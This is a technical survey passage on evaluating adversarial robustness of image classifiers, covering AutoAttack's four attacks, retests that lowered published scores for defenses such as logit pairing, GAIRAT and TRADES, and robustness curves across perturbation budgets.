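Croce and Hein compared losses and step rules on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The best all-round version of fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Keeping cross-entropy but adapting the step length left 54.00%. Changing the loss therefore lowered average accuracy about five times as much as changing the step rule. DLR did about as well as the margin loss on most models, but on some the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and it never left accuracy more than 5 points lower.

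An attack can also run several times. Random restarts begin the search from new points within the budget, which helps when the loss has many local peaks. Targeted runs push the image toward one chosen wrong class at a time. An untargeted margin attack instead pushes toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and it may fail to reach that class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein found that nine targeted DLR runs beat five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 models, though the targeted attack also had more runs.

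A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, then checks whether that change fits the budget. Gradient-free attacks use trial and error instead of the gradient.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines these ideas in four attacks with fixed settings. The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. It takes 100 steps, starting with a step length of twice the budget, or 16 pixel values at a budget of 8. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step, *z*, and then blends it with the previous movement:

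$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^{k}) + 0.25\,(x^{k} - x^{k-1})\big)$$

With 100 steps, the attack checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step length if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step length did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Long early steps explore the permitted region and shorter ones refine the best candidate, so nobody has to choose a step length for the model.

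The second attack runs APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class. For a target class *t*, and with *s*₄ as the fourth-highest logit, the loss is

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

The third is the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-distance attack that also makes nine targeted runs of 100 steps. It treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat, moves toward the nearest point on it, and repeats the process from there. FAB uses gradients of the logits rather than of a loss on probabilities, so it avoids the rounding problem with cross-entropy.

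Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients, so a distorted loss surface can't misdirect it the way it misdirects PGD. It randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to an error. The search starts with large squares, moves to smaller ones and stops after 5,000 queries to the model, so it may end before finding an error.

AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If *c*ₐ(*i*) is 1 when the model classifies picture *i* correctly under attack *a*, and 0 otherwise, the robust accuracy over *n* pictures is

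$$R_{AA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a}\, c_a(i)$$

Suppose a model classifies ten clean pictures correctly and the attacks have these results:

| Attack | Pictures it fools | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| FAB | 2, 3, 4 | 70% |
| Square Attack | 1, 5 | 80% |
| Worst case for each picture | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |

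Square Attack looks the weakest here, but it is the only attack that fools picture 5. Together, the four attacks fool half the pictures, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. Averaging the four accuracies would give 70% and taking the lowest would give 60%, so both would overstate robustness.

Different attacks mostly succeed on the same images when the model doesn't mislead them. In Croce and Hein's tests, a CIFAR-10 model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method kept 44.28% accuracy under the targeted DLR attack and 44.04% under the full suite of attacks. The attacks overlap less on models that mislead them. A model trained with altered labels as well as altered images kept 31.19% accuracy under the strongest single attack and 29.35% under the full suite.

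### Claimed and corrected scores

Croce and Hein retested 49 models with deterministic outputs and found lower robust accuracy than published for all but one. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, including eight for which it fell by more than 30. The exception differed from its published figure by 0.03 points, and its designers had already tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD variant.

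The size of the reductions is more informative than their number. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at exactly 8/255, 16 lost less than six points of robust accuracy (one of them gained 0.03) and the other nine lost more than 11. The first group includes the model trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, which fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Stronger attacks therefore lowered the accuracy of most adversarially trained models modestly, while the larger losses showed that the earlier evaluations of those models had failed.

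No single attack accounted for all the corrections. Targeted DLR beat the published evaluation on 45 of the 49 models, FAB on 39, cross-entropy APGD on 21 and Square Attack on 17. Square Attack beat the published figure for all nine handwritten-digit models. Targeted DLR was always within 12 points of the best attack on each model. Cross-entropy APGD was as much as 89 points behind, on a model that kept 89.48% accuracy under that attack and none under targeted DLR.

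### Logit pairing and the settings of PGD

An evaluator can sometimes expose a failure just by changing PGD's settings. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training a model to give similar logits for a clean image and its adversarial version. It reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted PGD with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

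In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the released model under the same threat model. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the designers' evaluation code lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Plots of the loss around test images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface lower and bumpier near the original image, so the attack needed more gradient steps to find errors that still existed.

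Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The retest therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but it did not directly measure the model behind the 27.9%. It also covered only the version of the method trained on clean pictures plus the pairing term, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the term with adversarial training.

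Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the combinations. They searched over step lengths and numbers of steps, then added random restarts. These are some of their results on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes, at a budget of 16/255:

| Training | 10 steps of 2, one start | 400 steps of 4, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|
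| Logit pairing without adversarial training, fine-tuned from ImageNet | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial examples | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial examples, with logit pairing | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| All adversarial examples | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| All adversarial examples, with logit pairing | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The fine-tuned logit-pairing model ranks first of the five under the weaker settings but last under the stronger ones. Pairing still adds about four points of accuracy under attack when half the training examples are adversarial, but when all of them are, it adds only 0.2 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 4.2. Mosbach and colleagues could not say whether even the remaining gains were real, since a distorted loss surface might still be preventing the attack from finding adversarial examples.

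Their tests on handwritten digits measure the effects of better steps and restarts separately. A related method that penalizes large logits had 70.6% accuracy under default PGD. Larger and more numerous steps reduced this to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5.0%. For some images, PGD succeeded only from a favorable starting point. With one start, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs left accuracy at 54.1%, so avoiding the model's own gradients does not guarantee a stronger attack.

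### Feature scattering and a second loss

The training attack in feature scattering doesn't use labels. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) altered a whole batch of images together to push the network's internal features away from those of the clean batch. The aim was to avoid label leaking and use the relationships between images. The method trains with a single attack step, although later papers often compare it with multi-step methods.

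Zhang and Wang tested the CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8 with 10, 20, 40 and 100 PGD steps, and it scored 70.9%, 70.5%, 70.3% and 68.6%. These similar scores all come from one algorithm and one loss. With the margin loss and 100 steps, the model scored 60.6%. Their PGD-trained comparison model scored about 45% in every test with 20 or more steps.

Croce and Hein got the following results for the released feature scattering model:

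| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 64.42% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% |
| APGD with untargeted DLR | 48.96% |
| FAB | 38.48% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 37.29% |
| AutoAttack, all four parts | 36.64% |

AutoAttack lowered the model's accuracy by 24 points from 60.6%, to below the level reached by ordinary adversarial training. An attack that adapted its step length but kept the old loss would have missed most of this drop. The targeted runs brought accuracy nearly 12 points lower than untargeted DLR did.

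Zhang and Wang's own results already contained a warning. At 20 steps, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered their model's accuracy by eight points but slightly raised the PGD-trained model's. On CIFAR-100, the same switch reduced feature scattering's accuracy from 47.2% to 34.6%. They interpreted the margin-loss results as further evidence of robustness because their model still beat the alternatives. They also tested it on adversarial examples made on other networks, and its accuracy stayed near 80% or above. Those examples were far weaker than FAB or targeted DLR, so the result was little evidence that the model would withstand a stronger attack.

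### Reweighting the training examples

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) keeps the multi-step training attack but gives more weight to pictures that are easy to attack. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a network has limited capacity and should spend it on pictures near the boundary between classes. During training, PGD counts the steps κ, out of a maximum *K*, for which the network still classifies the picture correctly. The weight is

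$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

before the trainer rescales the weights in each batch. With λ = 0 and *K* = 10, a picture that fails immediately gets a weight of almost 1, one that lasts five steps gets 0.5, and one that survives all ten gets less than 0.0001. The network therefore learns almost nothing from pictures on which the training attack fails.

At the end of training, GAIRAT scored 53.76% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the model and multiplied its logits by 10 while computing the attack. Accuracy fell to 43.89%, and to 43.27% with more steps and five restarts. The same multiplication weakened the attack against ordinary adversarial training, whose accuracy rose to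 52.61%. GAIRAT's lowest score was therefore about three points below that of ordinary adversarial training, although it had scored seven points higher under the original PGD-20 attack.

Multiplying the logits works because it concentrates the cross-entropy gradient on the wrong class with the highest logit. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0 and two wrong classes have 0.8 and 0.6. Of the weight the gradient puts on wrong classes, 55% goes to the class at 0.8 and 45% to the other. With the logits multiplied by 10, the first share rises to 88%. As the factor grows, the gradient's direction approaches that of the margin loss, until rounding reduces the gradient to zero. The CIFAR-10 model on which Croce and Hein demonstrated gradient masking needed its logits scaled down instead, because they were too far apart.

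*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) measured the margin by which the correct class's logit exceeded the highest wrong one on each training image. Ordinary adversarial training produced two groups, with large margins on easy images and small ones on hard images. GAIRAT and similar methods produced a single group near zero, because they reduced the margins on easy images without increasing those on hard ones. Almost all these methods beat ordinary adversarial training under PGD-20 but did worse than it under the worst case of AutoAttack's components.

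A small margin does not prove that a picture is easy to attack, because dividing all logits by a constant shrinks every margin without changing any decision. Kanai and colleagues make the condition precise. If a change of size ε can move the correct logit by at most *L*ᵧε and any other by at most *L*ε, no attack within the budget can succeed when

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i \ge (L + L_y)\,\varepsilon$$

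A model with small margins can therefore still be robust if its logits change slowly enough as the image changes. GAIRAT's lower scores under stronger attacks show that its logits changed too quickly.

GAIRAT's designers conceded that it resists PGD very well but does not resist all attacks equally well. They argued that nobody should expect training against one attack to protect against every other. That is a reasonable prediction about training, but their threat model allowed any change within the budget, so a better score against PGD alone is not an improvement in robustness.

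### Two runs of TRADES

The same training recipe can produce a normal model on one run and a misleading score on the next. TRADES, a 2019 method that remains a common baseline, trains the model to classify clean pictures correctly and to give similar outputs for clean and altered ones. It minimizes

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

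where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the robustness term. The inner attack tries to change the model's output rather than to raise the loss on the correct label. Comparing the outputs for clean and altered pictures makes TRADES resemble logit pairing.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, using a ten-step training attack. Two runs had the same settings (β = 3, batches of 256 pictures and a learning rate of 0.1) and different random seeds:

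| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD-10 | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD with DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack, all four parts | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Choosing between these runs by PGD-10 accuracy would select the one that is half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack is the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks on the regular run and by far the strongest on the unstable one, which is a sign of masked gradients. Even so, the unstable run's accuracy was more than nine points lower under APGD than under PGD-10 with the same loss. Better step lengths helped far more here than they did on average in Croce and Hein's tests.

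Li and colleagues then repeated the training ten times at each of several settings. They called a run unstable when its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The number of unstable runs out of ten was as follows:

| Batch size | Learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
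| 128 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Small β, small batches and high learning rates all make the failure more likely. At β = 3, no runs failed with batches of 512, but all of them did with batches of 128. The number of classes seems to matter too. With batches of 256 and β = 1, one of six runs was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, two of three runs failed at β = 1, all three at β = 3 and none at β = 6.

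These runs used a constant learning rate, but Li and colleagues also tried the usual practice of lowering it twice during training. All three runs at β = 1 still failed, averaging 28.80% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack, while none failed at β = 3 or 6. This failure does not affect every published TRADES score. Croce and Hein found that the accuracy of a released CIFAR-10 model fell only from 56.43% to 53.08%, and Square Attack was the weakest attack on it.

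To trace the failure, Li and colleagues used the gradient at the point where PGD stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. The estimate is near zero when the attack has converged. In the unstable run they examined, it jumped around epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD-10 barely changed. In some epochs the model classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, as in label leaking. Within epoch 102, the weight updates spiked in batches where the gradient of the KL term also spiked, while the cross-entropy term stayed steady.

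Li and colleagues concluded that reducing the difference between clean and altered outputs makes the model overfit to the training attack. The timing fits this explanation, but the detailed batch records come from a single run, and the spikes occur together, so it is unclear which change came first.

Some runs recovered without intervention, apparently after a difficult batch had caused a large weight update. This suggested adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever the convergence measure passes a threshold. With this change and the same seeds as the unstable runs, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, almost level with the 20.09% of regular runs. Average accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, so a researcher who used only PGD-10 would have rejected the change as harmful.

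### Whether a fixed suite is enough

Designers would have found most of these failures earlier if they had run a standard set of attacks. A fixed set also makes scores comparable and gives designers fewer chances to choose, deliberately or not, settings that overstate their model's robustness. These are the main arguments for the minimum test that Croce and Hein proposed.

The main evidence for tailored attacks comes from the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020. Almost no defense papers tried adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Many of these papers, however, reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without adjusting it to the new one. For each of the thirteen, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and code, proposed a reason why the original evaluation might have failed, and built the simplest attack that would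 test it. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Most of the work was choosing a loss that gradient descent could optimize and whose higher values always meant a more successful attack.

Four of the thirteen also appear in Croce and Hein's tests, and AutoAttack exposed serious problems in all four. One is *k*-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the *k* largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to a picture therefore cause abrupt jumps in the network's output, which makes gradients useless. The defense's accuracy fell from a claimed 52.4% to 18.50% under AutoAttack. Square Attack caused most of the drop, while FAB failed on every picture.

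The same model also shows the limits of fixed attack settings. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one start, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. AutoAttack had already shown that the defense was weak, but the accuracy it measured was about twice as high.

ME-Net, another of the four, alters images at random before classifying them. To test it, Croce and Hein had to modify AutoAttack, averaging 20 gradient computations at each step and leaving out FAB and Square Attack. ME-Net combined with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 52.8% under attack, but the modified AutoAttack reduced it to 26.3%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. If the added component weakens the attack used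 in training, the model trains on weak adversarial examples and does not learn to resist stronger ones.

Other defenses try to detect attacked images and reject them. AutoAttack's losses measure only whether the label is wrong, so AutoAttack doesn't optimize for evading the detector. Tramèr and colleagues often defeated detectors by altering the input until its features inside the network matched those of a natural image from another class.

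Whether an attack needs tailoring therefore depends on what the defense changes. Logit pairing, feature scattering, GAIRAT and TRADES change only the training, so they produce an ordinary network with ordinary gradients and logits, which AutoAttack can test without modification. Random components, discontinuous layers and detectors change what an attack has to do, and a low score from the standard suite is then more informative than a high one. *k*-Winners-Take-All suggests that even when the suite runs normally, the evaluator should give Square Attack more queries before trusting the score if it is the strongest attack in the suite.

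Researchers have also tried to automate part of the tailoring. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) searches for a combination of AutoAttack's components that succeeds often with little computation. This removes some manual choices, but the search can only use the attacks it starts with.

### RobustBench and current practice

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also lists the lowest known accuracy for each model, to account for tailored attacks. Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, 20 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ2 changes of 0.5, and 38 CIFAR-100 models for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. Each entry records the network's design and whether training used extra data. These details matter when comparing training methods, because a higher score may come from a larger network or more images rather than a better method.

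Papers still vary in the tests they run. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and a margin-based attack, along with the worst case across these four for each image. It reports AutoAttack separately. FGSM and the two PGD tests are closely related, so most of the diversity in that worst case comes from the margin-based attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of AutoAttack as too weak to matter and tests on a quarter of the images, which gives scores about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

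Croce and Hein's results support leaving out FAB for strong models. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models they tested at 8/255, targeted DLR beat FAB every time and came within a quarter of a point of the full suite. But FAB was the strongest attack on several models that lost more than 20 points. Dropping it is therefore riskier for new models than for those that have already passed the full test.

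Under AutoAttack, the best scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have risen steadily. A model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method scored 44.04%, and by 2019 a model trained with additional data reached 59.53%. A 2020 model in the RobustBench data reproduced by *Auto-ART* (2026) scored 65.87%. Bunzel's comparison includes CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, and the highest score among them is 75.28%.

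## Attacking with a larger budget than the one used in training

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has at most 75.28% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255. Its accuracy can't be higher at 16/255, because every change allowed at 8/255 is still allowed, but it could be 60% or almost zero. Researchers repeat the attack with larger budgets to measure how far a model's robustness extends beyond the changes used in training, and to check whether the attack works at all.

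### The robustness curve

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Let *d*\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model mislabel input *x*, or zero if the model already mislabels it. The model withstands every change to *x* within ε exactly when *d*\*(*x*) is greater than ε. Over *n* test inputs, the curve is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,d^{*}(x_i) > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

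where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the smallest harmful changes to five pictures are 0, 3, 7, 9 and 14 pixel steps. Accuracy is 80% on clean pictures, 40% at a budget of 8 and zero at 14. The area under the curve equals the average of the five distances, 6.6 steps, which summarizes robustness without singling out a budget.

The smallest adversarial perturbation an attack finds is at least as large as the smallest one that exists, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value at every budget.

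An evaluator can measure the curve by running a fixed-budget attack such as PGD separately at each value of ε. To save computation, Carlini and colleagues recommend a binary search for each input. If the attack fails at ε = 16 and succeeds at ε = 32, the evaluator tries 24 next. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used this method to draw curves for 16 models. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, which is true of a perfect attack but not of all real attacks.

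The alternative is to run one minimum-norm attack (also called a minimum-distance attack), such as FAB, on each input. Scionis and colleagues built another attack of this kind from APGD. It first estimates the distance to the nearest wrong label by treating the model as linear. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this estimate is the margin between the logits divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A margin of 2 and a sum of 100 give a starting radius of 0.02, or about 5/255. The attack then takes gradient steps within that radius. If a step produces a wrong label, the attack shrinks the radius toward the size of the smallest successful change so far; otherwise it expands the radius. These adjustments get smaller as the run goes on.

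Sorting the resulting distances gives the whole curve at once, but a curve built this way can never rise, even if the attack is poor. Only separate runs at different budgets can reveal an attack that gets weaker as its budget grows.

### Checking that the attack works

An attack should succeed at least as often at a larger budget as at a smaller one, since the larger budget also allows every change the smaller one does. A lower success rate means the attack has missed adversarial examples, as FGSM did at 6/255 on the collapsed network that Teymourian and colleagues tested.

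An attack with a larger budget needs more steps or larger ones. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. The seven steps of size 2 that Mądry and colleagues used in training can move a pixel value by at most 14 from its starting point. With a budget of 32, the permitted range is up to 64 pixel values wide, so the attack can't cross it. A curve may therefore level off at large budgets because the attack took too few steps.

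At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture the same gray. The classifier gives that gray picture a single label, so robust accuracy is at most 10% with ten equally common classes. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any picture with any other, and accuracy must fall to zero unless the model gives everything the same label. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues expect accuracy to suffer at much smaller budgets, because noise with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.2 already makes most of the pictures unrecognizable.

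One result from Dong and colleagues fails this check. They used NES, a gradient-free attack, on a CIFAR-10 model that adds random noise inside the network. The smallest successful change had a median of 0.293, so half the pictures were apparently still classified correctly after changes large enough to make most pictures unrecognizable. On the same model, the basic iterative method, adapted to average over the randomness, had a median of 0.018. Dong and colleagues suggest that the random outputs made NES's gradient estimates useless. At the usual budget of 8/255, the model kept 79.7% accuracy under NES, which would have looked plausible without the rest of the curve.

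The check can also expose a faulty PGD evaluation. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, adversarially trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, first at a budget of 0.3 and then at 0.5. The network scored 80% at 0.5 against PGD with the training settings, which is above the maximum any classifier can truly achieve. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps reduced the score to 30%. Taking 2,000 steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%, still above that maximum.

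Shaeiri and colleagues then repeated the training at 0.5 with 200 much finer PGD steps. The new network scored only 30% under that attack, and even the original coarse attack now worked on it. They concluded that the first network had overfitted to a weak version of PGD, just as FGSM-trained networks overfit to a single-step attack. The stronger attacks hardly changed the score of a third network, which was trained and tested at 0.4. That is some evidence that its score is real, but the gray picture can't be used to check it, because turning every image gray takes a budget of 0.5.

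### How quickly robustness fades

Mądry and colleagues plotted robustness curves for the networks they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their MNIST network, trained at a budget of 0.3, kept 89.3% accuracy at that budget under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Its accuracy dropped sharply just past 0.3. They reported no such drop for CIFAR-10.

The MNIST network's first layer suggests a reason. It has 32 filters, but after adversarial training only three were in use, each with a single nonzero weight. For a pixel of value *x*, such a filter computes

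$$\max(0,\; \alpha x - \beta)$$

where α and β are constants, so it outputs zero for any pixel darker than β/α. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black (0) or nearly white (1). If the threshold is 0.4, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 without any effect on the filter. With a budget of 0.45, the pixel passes the threshold and the change reaches the rest of the network.

A defense based on threshold filters would fail abruptly, which matches the sudden drop in the curve, though Mądry and colleagues did not test whether the filters cause the drop. Thresholds are also not sufficient for robustness. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features by hand into networks without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image. Color photographs contain many intermediate values, so a threshold would also remove much of the information a CIFAR-10 network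 needs.

Later experiments measured the decline. Shaeiri and colleagues tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 models with 200-step PGD. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of grayscale clothing images, and tested them with 20-step PGD and three restarts. The last column gives the accuracy of a second model, trained at the larger budget.

| Images | Training budget | Accuracy at that budget | Larger test budget | Accuracy there | Model trained at the larger budget |
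|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91% | 0.4 | 15% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 73.0% | 0.2 | 8.4% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53% | 16/255 | 18% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53% | 32/255 | 1% | 16% |

Every model does worse as the budget grows, so the last column is needed to interpret the decline. On MNIST, the task is barely harder at 0.4 than at 0.3 for a network trained at 0.4, so nearly all of the 76-point loss comes from the choice of training budget. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 35 points between 8/255 and 16/255, and training at 16/255 recovers only 14 of them, so most of that loss comes from the greater difficulty of the task.

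Shaeiri and colleagues couldn't train at the larger budgets from random initial weights. On MNIST, the training loss stopped falling for budgets above about 0.35, and changing the architecture, optimizer or learning rate didn't help. A network already trained at 0.3 needed only five more passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy at 0.4. Raising the budget from zero by 0.01 after each pass also worked on MNIST and reached 91%. On CIFAR-10, this gradual method failed under every schedule they tried.

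The decline was hard to predict from tests at the training budget. Durgule adversarially trained one network at a budget of 0.1 and another at 0.2. Under attack at 0.1, their accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, respectively. Their loss curves over the PGD steps at that budget were also nearly identical, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440. At a budget of 0.2, their accuracies differed by 60 percentage points.

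All these figures come from PGD, the algorithm the models trained against, so a stronger attack could lower them. The low scores beyond the training budget are conclusive evidence that the models are vulnerable there, because PGD found adversarial examples that fool them.

### Rankings at different budgets

Dong and colleagues found that the choice of budget can change which of two models is more accurate under attack, because accuracy falls at different rates as the budget grows. They compared TRADES with ordinary PGD training, using CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255. TRADES was more accurate under white-box attacks at 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). They recommended that researchers report whole curves of accuracy against budget instead of scores at one budget. This reversal has limited practical importance, since 0.15 is near the level at which most CIFAR-10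 pictures become unrecognizable.

Scionis and colleagues argued for curves with a larger experiment, using 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each. They ran seven minimum-norm attack algorithms, and also ran them with random restarts and with chosen target classes. For each image, they kept the smallest change found by any attack that fooled the model. The resulting curve, which they call the attack frontier, is the lowest estimate of robustness that their set of attacks can produce.

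They score a single attack by how closely its curve approaches the frontier:

$$\mathrm{AOI} = \frac{R(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A}{R(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_{\text{frontier}}}$$

*A* is the area under the attack's curve, *A* with the subscript is the area under the frontier, *R*(0) is clean accuracy, and ε with the subscript is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Multiplying *R*(0) by that budget gives the area that would remain if the attack never succeeded. If that area is 18, the frontier's is 8 and the attack's is 8.5, the attack optimality index is (18 − 8.5)/(18 − 8), or 95%.

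Running every attack in full takes a lot of computation, so a greedy procedure chooses a combination that needs less. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the index most per additional query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the models to choose combinations of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then tested those combinations on the other 13.

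At 12,000 queries, the combinations had at least as high an index as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models under ℓ2 and on ten under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ margin was small, with the combinations averaging 99.57% against about 99.2% for AutoAttack. Part of that difference may come from how AutoAttack's curve was measured. Because AutoAttack gives no distances, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines, which lie above the true curve where it is convex. At 8/255, the single ℓ∞ budget at which AutoAttack normally reports, it left accuracy 0.2 points lower on average than the combinations did. The new combinations are therefore mainly useful for measuring whole curves, and they do not replace AutoAttack as a test at 8/255.

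Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at each of the ten budgets. As the budget changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

These counts overstate how much testing with larger budgets would change the ranking. They cover the whole range, including budgets below the usual one, where the order depends more on clean accuracy. Rankings also exaggerate small differences. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models scored between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a shift of about two points could move a model by five places. In addition, most of the 20 models were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, so the ℓ2 ranking tested them on a norm they were not trained for.

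Some model rankings clearly reversed beyond the usual budget. On CIFAR-10, one model scored 71.1% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and another scored 58.9%, but the second was ahead at larger budgets. On ImageNet, a model that led another by 53.9% to 45.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 also fell behind at larger budgets. This was the only ℓ∞ pair that Scionis and colleagues observed reversing only beyond the usual budget.

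Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defenses by the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. For each image, they find the smallest perturbation that fools each model and keep the largest of these values. The results give the curve of a hypothetical model that matches the most robust real model on every image. A model's defense optimality index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this one. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the top model had an index of 87.7%, and the next two had 83.8% and 83.7%. But at 8/255, the top model had 66.5% accuracy, while the other two had 67.8%. The top model's curve must therefore lie above theirs at other budgets, probably larger ones, so there may be more ranking reversals under ℓ∞ than the one they describe.

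The index removes the need to choose a single budget, but giving equal weight to equal intervals of ε is also a choice. A developer who cares only about changes too small to notice has little reason to prefer a model for its robustness at 30/255. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show at which budgets a model is robust, and advise users to consider which budgets matter to them.

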